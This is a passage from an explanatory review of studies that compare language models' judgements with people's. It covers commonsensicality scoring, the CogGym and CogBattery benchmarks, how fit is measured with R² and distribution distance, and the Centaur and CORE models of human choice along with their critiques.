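$$\text{commonsensicality} = \sqrt{\text{consensus} \times \text{awareness}}$$

The researchers scored 35 models in the same way and compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the people. Twenty-five models fell below the median person, and Claude 3 Opus beat only about a third of people. The score measures how conventional a person's or model's answers are, so anyone who rejects a popular saying for a good reason loses points.

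Nguyen and his co-authors also scored each statement by how far a whole group agrees on it. For example, 86% of people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 95% thought others would agree. Consensus is the distance from an even split, here 2 × 0.86 − 1, or about 0.73, and awareness is 0.95. The statement's score is the square root of their product, 0.83. For a model, the researchers treated the probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes. GPT-3.5's probabilities for the same two questions were 95% and 40%, so its score is √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60.

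Across all the statements, the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with people's, while the scores from two random halves of the human sample had a correlation of 0.60. GPT-4o's correlation with people was only 0.13, which may be partly due to the method. Training for conversation tends to push a model's probabilities towards 0 or 1, so they might not reflect disagreement among people even if the model could predict it.

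### One file for people and models

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on a much wider range of judgements. The CogGym collection has 258 experiments from 100 papers about everyday reasoning, including what other people know, what caused an accident, what is morally acceptable and how objects move. Most of the questions have no right answer.

The researchers describe each experiment once, in a file containing the instructions, the text, images or videos, and the permitted responses. Software turns this file into both a web page for people and a prompt for models, to avoid the mismatched conditions that spoiled the comparison on nested sentences. An AI agent drafts the file from the original study's materials, and a researcher compares the result with the original and sends it back for correction until the two match. This takes about an hour per experiment.

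Each prompt gives the model the instructions and a single trial, whereas people usually work through a series of trials and can compare one case with another. The models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, answered each trial ten times.

### Measuring the fit

The main measure is R², the square of the correlation between a model's average answers and people's. Suppose people and three invented models rate how much blame someone deserves in four stories, on a scale from 0 to 100:

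| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | |
| Model A | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 1 |
| Model B | 40 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 0.36 |
| Model C | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1 |

Model A's rating of the first story is much harsher than people's, but its ratings rise steadily with theirs, so its R² is 1. Model B follows the general trend but puts neighbouring stories in the wrong order. Its correlation with human ratings is 0.6, which gives an R² of 0.36. Model C reverses every human judgement, yet its R² is also 1 because squaring the correlation removes the minus sign. Such an exact reversal is unlikely across many stories, but R² alone wouldn't reveal it.

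Even a perfect model of human judgement couldn't reach an R² of exactly 1, because the average of a few dozen people depends partly on who took part. To estimate this noise, researchers split the participants at random into two halves and correlate the halves' average answers. Half a sample is noisier than the whole, so they adjust the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

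If the halves correlate at 0.8, two full-sized groups should correlate at about 0.89, which gives an R² of 0.79. The same formula raises the 0.60 in the study of common sense to 0.75, so the best model there was further behind people than it appears from the raw figures.

R² uses only averages, so it can't show whether a model captures disagreement among people. If half of people give a blame rating of 20 and the other half give 80, a model that always answers 50 matches the average but no one's actual rating. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure how far the answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, every answer has to move 30 points on a 100-point scale, so the distance is 0.30. They use a similar measure for multiple-choice questions.

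For this measure, the researchers asked each model to forecast how a group of people would answer. A model's own repeated answers vary too little, with Claude Opus showing 10% as much variation as people and Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%. When the researchers used Gemini's repeated answers instead of its forecasts, its median distance from people on text rose from 0.11 to 0.29, about as bad as spreading the answers evenly over the scale. Gemini can describe human disagreement fairly well, but its repeated answers don't reproduce it.

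### Where the models matched people

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| R², people | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| R², random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Distance, best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Distance, people | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Distance, even spread | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest R² in all three columns. On video, the best forecast of people's answers was only slightly better than assuming the answers were spread evenly.

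Gemini's average R² of 0.43 on video experiments seems inconsistent with its average of 0.23 on the 62 video experiments that had enough data on individual participants to calculate a human reference. If Gemini completed all 85 video experiments and both averages are right, it must have averaged about 0.97 on the other 23, which would be above the human reference. That is hard to believe, so one of the averages may be wrong, though both are far below the human reference.

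Among models whose size is public, larger ones match human judgements more closely on text, images and video. At a given size, newer models had no clear advantage on text or images and a small one on video, of 0.026 a year. OpenAI's closed models, whose sizes aren't public, also made little progress on text, where GPT-4o had an R² of 0.52 and the much newer GPT-5.2 had 0.51. On images, R² rose from 0.30 to 0.47 between the same two models.

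Wu and colleagues contrast this slow improvement with models' near-perfect scores on tests of mathematics and coding. They suggest that developers can easily train models on problems with checkable answers, but not on judgements such as blame. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The two rates of progress are also hard to compare, because a gain of 0.1 in R² has no equivalent in percentage points of correct answers.

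Gemini matched people least well on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. In one experiment, a cloth covers an object, and participants choose which of two uncovered objects is underneath. Of 29 people, 97% correctly chose a bicycle, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time. Gemini's explanation was that the cloth outlined a flat surface with four legs, as if the folds were the object's shape.

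It's unclear how much of this weakness is about physics, because the physical experiments also tend to have the most complicated scenes. A mistake in reading a picture can look like a failure of reasoning. In another experiment, pirates walk past a map without picking it up and go straight to where they dig. People inferred that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, giving an average rating of 82 out of 100. GPT-5.2's average was 36, and in one explanation it misread the picture, stating that the pirates had made a detour to get the map.

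The topic of an experiment poorly predicts how well a model will match human judgements. Gemini's fit ranged from near zero to almost perfect within a single topic, and sometimes varied widely between experiments in the same paper.

### Other explanations for the gap

The low scores could reflect unreliable human data or mistakes in converting the experiments. To test this, Wu and colleagues picked 15 experiments at random and ran the CogGym versions with 521 new participants. The new averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. If the conversion had badly distorted the tasks, the new participants' answers would also have differed from the original ones, so this is strong evidence that much of the gap is real.

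But the gap varies between experiments. Gemini came within 0.12 of the new participants or beat them in eight of the 15 experiments, while five others account for about four-fifths of the total gap. In one video experiment, for instance, the new participants scored 0.92 and Gemini 0.21. The replication suggests that 0.93 is a hard standard to meet for text, since new groups, mostly of 30 to 50 people, fell short of such figures in most experiments.

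Models can also differ from people by reasoning better, as they do on syllogisms, where the best models no longer share people's belief bias. But better reasoning doesn't explain the gap in the 11 CogGym experiments whose papers report accuracy. People averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, and Gemini tended to fit people's judgements better where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. These experiments make up only 4% of the collection, though, and such a small sample could easily miss a real difference in accuracy. For most of the other experiments, it isn't clear what "better than people" would mean.

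Finally, to check for contamination, the researchers removed identifying details from 175 experiments and asked models to name the papers from memory. Gemini gave the exact title for 29 of them, Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Models didn't match human judgements significantly better on experiments whose titles they came closer to recalling. This is weak evidence against contamination, because a model could have learned a study's results without remembering its title. But contamination would probably make a model's answers more like the published human ones, so it would cast more doubt on the high scores than on the conclusion that models fall short.

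### Similar effects, different errors

A model can show the same psychological effect as people and still make quite different mistakes, so testing only for the effect can miss those differences. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared their results with published human results. In one task, letters appear one at a time, and the solver has to respond when a letter matches the one two places back. Both people and models were more likely to respond wrongly to a lure, such as a letter that appeared recently in a different position, than to an ordinary non-matching letter. But models responded wrongly to 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people.

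The Stroop task shows a similar contrast. The solver has to name the colour a word is printed in, even when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. In the text version, a label gives the print colour. People's accuracy fell from 97.6% when word and colour matched to 92.5% when they conflicted, while models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The drop nearly disappeared in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, but in the letter task those nine made as many extra errors as the rest.

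Models' stated confidence was also less informative than people's. People gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time, compared with 57% for models and 50% expected by chance. The probabilities that models assigned to their answers separated right from wrong much better, at 76% for the 41 models where the researchers could measure them well. Many models therefore had information about their likely errors that their stated confidence didn't convey.

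When asked to place a high or low bet on their answers, 37 of the 54 models always chose the same amount. Gemma 3 27B, for example, always bet low even though it was right 86.7% of the time. These fixed bets probably reflect a preference for certain labels more than caution, because when the bets were labelled A and B, most models kept choosing the same letter whichever amount it stood for.

The human participants did not take these text versions, which had no time limits and often left earlier material in view. Only three of the models were allowed to reason before answering, and only those three separated matches from lures better than people did. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best current models, which are mostly closed and can reason at length.

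*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, the solver searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves. The models always had this record, but GPT-5 scored only 0.63 in one version that showed the boxes as a picture. Adding the same information as text raised its score to 0.99.

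Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to use information they are given. The human result supports the claim about people. GPT-5's improvement fits the claim about models, but it fits equally well if GPT-5 only had trouble reading the picture and could use the information once it was in words.

CogGym also tested whether the same conditions were hard for people and models. The rank correlation with people's scores was 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, about the same as between two typical people. For the other eight models, it was near zero or negative. The reported p-values imply that each correlation is based on only about ten conditions, so the difference between 0.72 and 0.79 means little, but the gap between these two models and the other eight is large.

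### A model trained on human choices

Researchers can also train a model to match people, rather than test how well ordinary models do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments and wrote each experiment out as text. To make their model, Centaur, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far.

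They measured fit by the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Converting that average L back with e^−L gives a typical probability:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
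| A familiar game with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | none |

The rows aren't comparable because the experiments offered different numbers of options. Within each row, Centaur predicted people's choices best. The logic questions are the hardest test, since the training data included no studies of logical reasoning. Centaur also scored about the same as people in a gambling game when it continued from its own earlier choices instead of a person's.

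On CogGym's text experiments, Centaur had an R² of 0.42, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B had 0.48. The comparison isn't perfect, because that version of Llama had been trained to follow instructions and the version Centaur was built on had not. Still, training on millions of human choices, mostly about learning and decisions, didn't make Centaur especially good at predicting judgements about blame or other minds.

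### What the critics tested

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to know what the task is. On the four tasks where it fits people best, they removed the instructions, removed everything except the sequence of choices, or replaced the instructions with one to always answer J. With the instructions removed or replaced, Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the choices left, it did so on two. Xie and Zhu had earlier found that Centaur kept its lead when they removed crucial information from the instructions.

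These results show that Centaur can beat the specialised models without understanding the task, perhaps by using patterns such as repeated or alternating choices. But it predicted people significantly better with the original instructions on every task, so the results don't show that it ignores instructions. The instruction to answer J is also a weak test, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did next. If the record shows the participant choosing other letters, a good predictor should disregard the instruction.

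*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news story in *Science*, describes tests of Centaur by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and it gave reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to. This is good evidence that Centaur lacks basic human limits and can fail badly outside the kinds of experiment it was trained on.

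### Does predicting people explain them?

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his colleagues argue that Centaur would explain little even if it passed such tests. A digital clock can show the same time as a mechanical one, but studying the digital clock doesn't teach anyone how gears work. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that the same method could model any behaviour, including behaviour that isn't human. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, like the human participants in one study, predicted people's moves in economic games much better than an artificial player's. The finished model is therefore somewhat specific to people, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the same training on another species' choices would presumably have produced a model of that species.

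Live Science asked the team behind Centaur about a later critique but received no response before publication. The team's original paper contains a partial answer, as it shows Centaur helping researchers find an explanation, though the model is not itself an explanation. In an old experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, where people picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with one that weighs both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability. The new rule fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did, and anyone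 can read and test it.

*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, October 2026) introduced CORE, a far smaller model built from established psychological principles. It stores experiences in layers of memory, where old ones fade, and records only what differs from its predictions. After training on 7 million choices from 137 experiments, it predicted new participants' choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. The comparison may favour CORE, because it had trained on data from other participants in all 62 studies, while Centaur's older training data may not have covered them all.

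CORE comes closer to an explanation because researchers can remove one principle at a time and see what is lost. In simulated experiments, the full model reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. It reproduced 42 without fading memories and 22 with only one layer. This shows which parts the model needs, though people could produce the same effects in another way.

CORE did best on experiments about exploring unfamiliar options, where it reproduced all 11 effects, and worst on language and social judgement, where it reproduced seven of 12. Binz and Schulz suggest that many of the language and social tasks depend on knowledge people bring from outside the laboratory, while CORE has learned only from records of experiments. Judging how much blame a driver deserves takes that kind of knowledge, so CORE's principles don't yet explain the judgements that CogGym measures.
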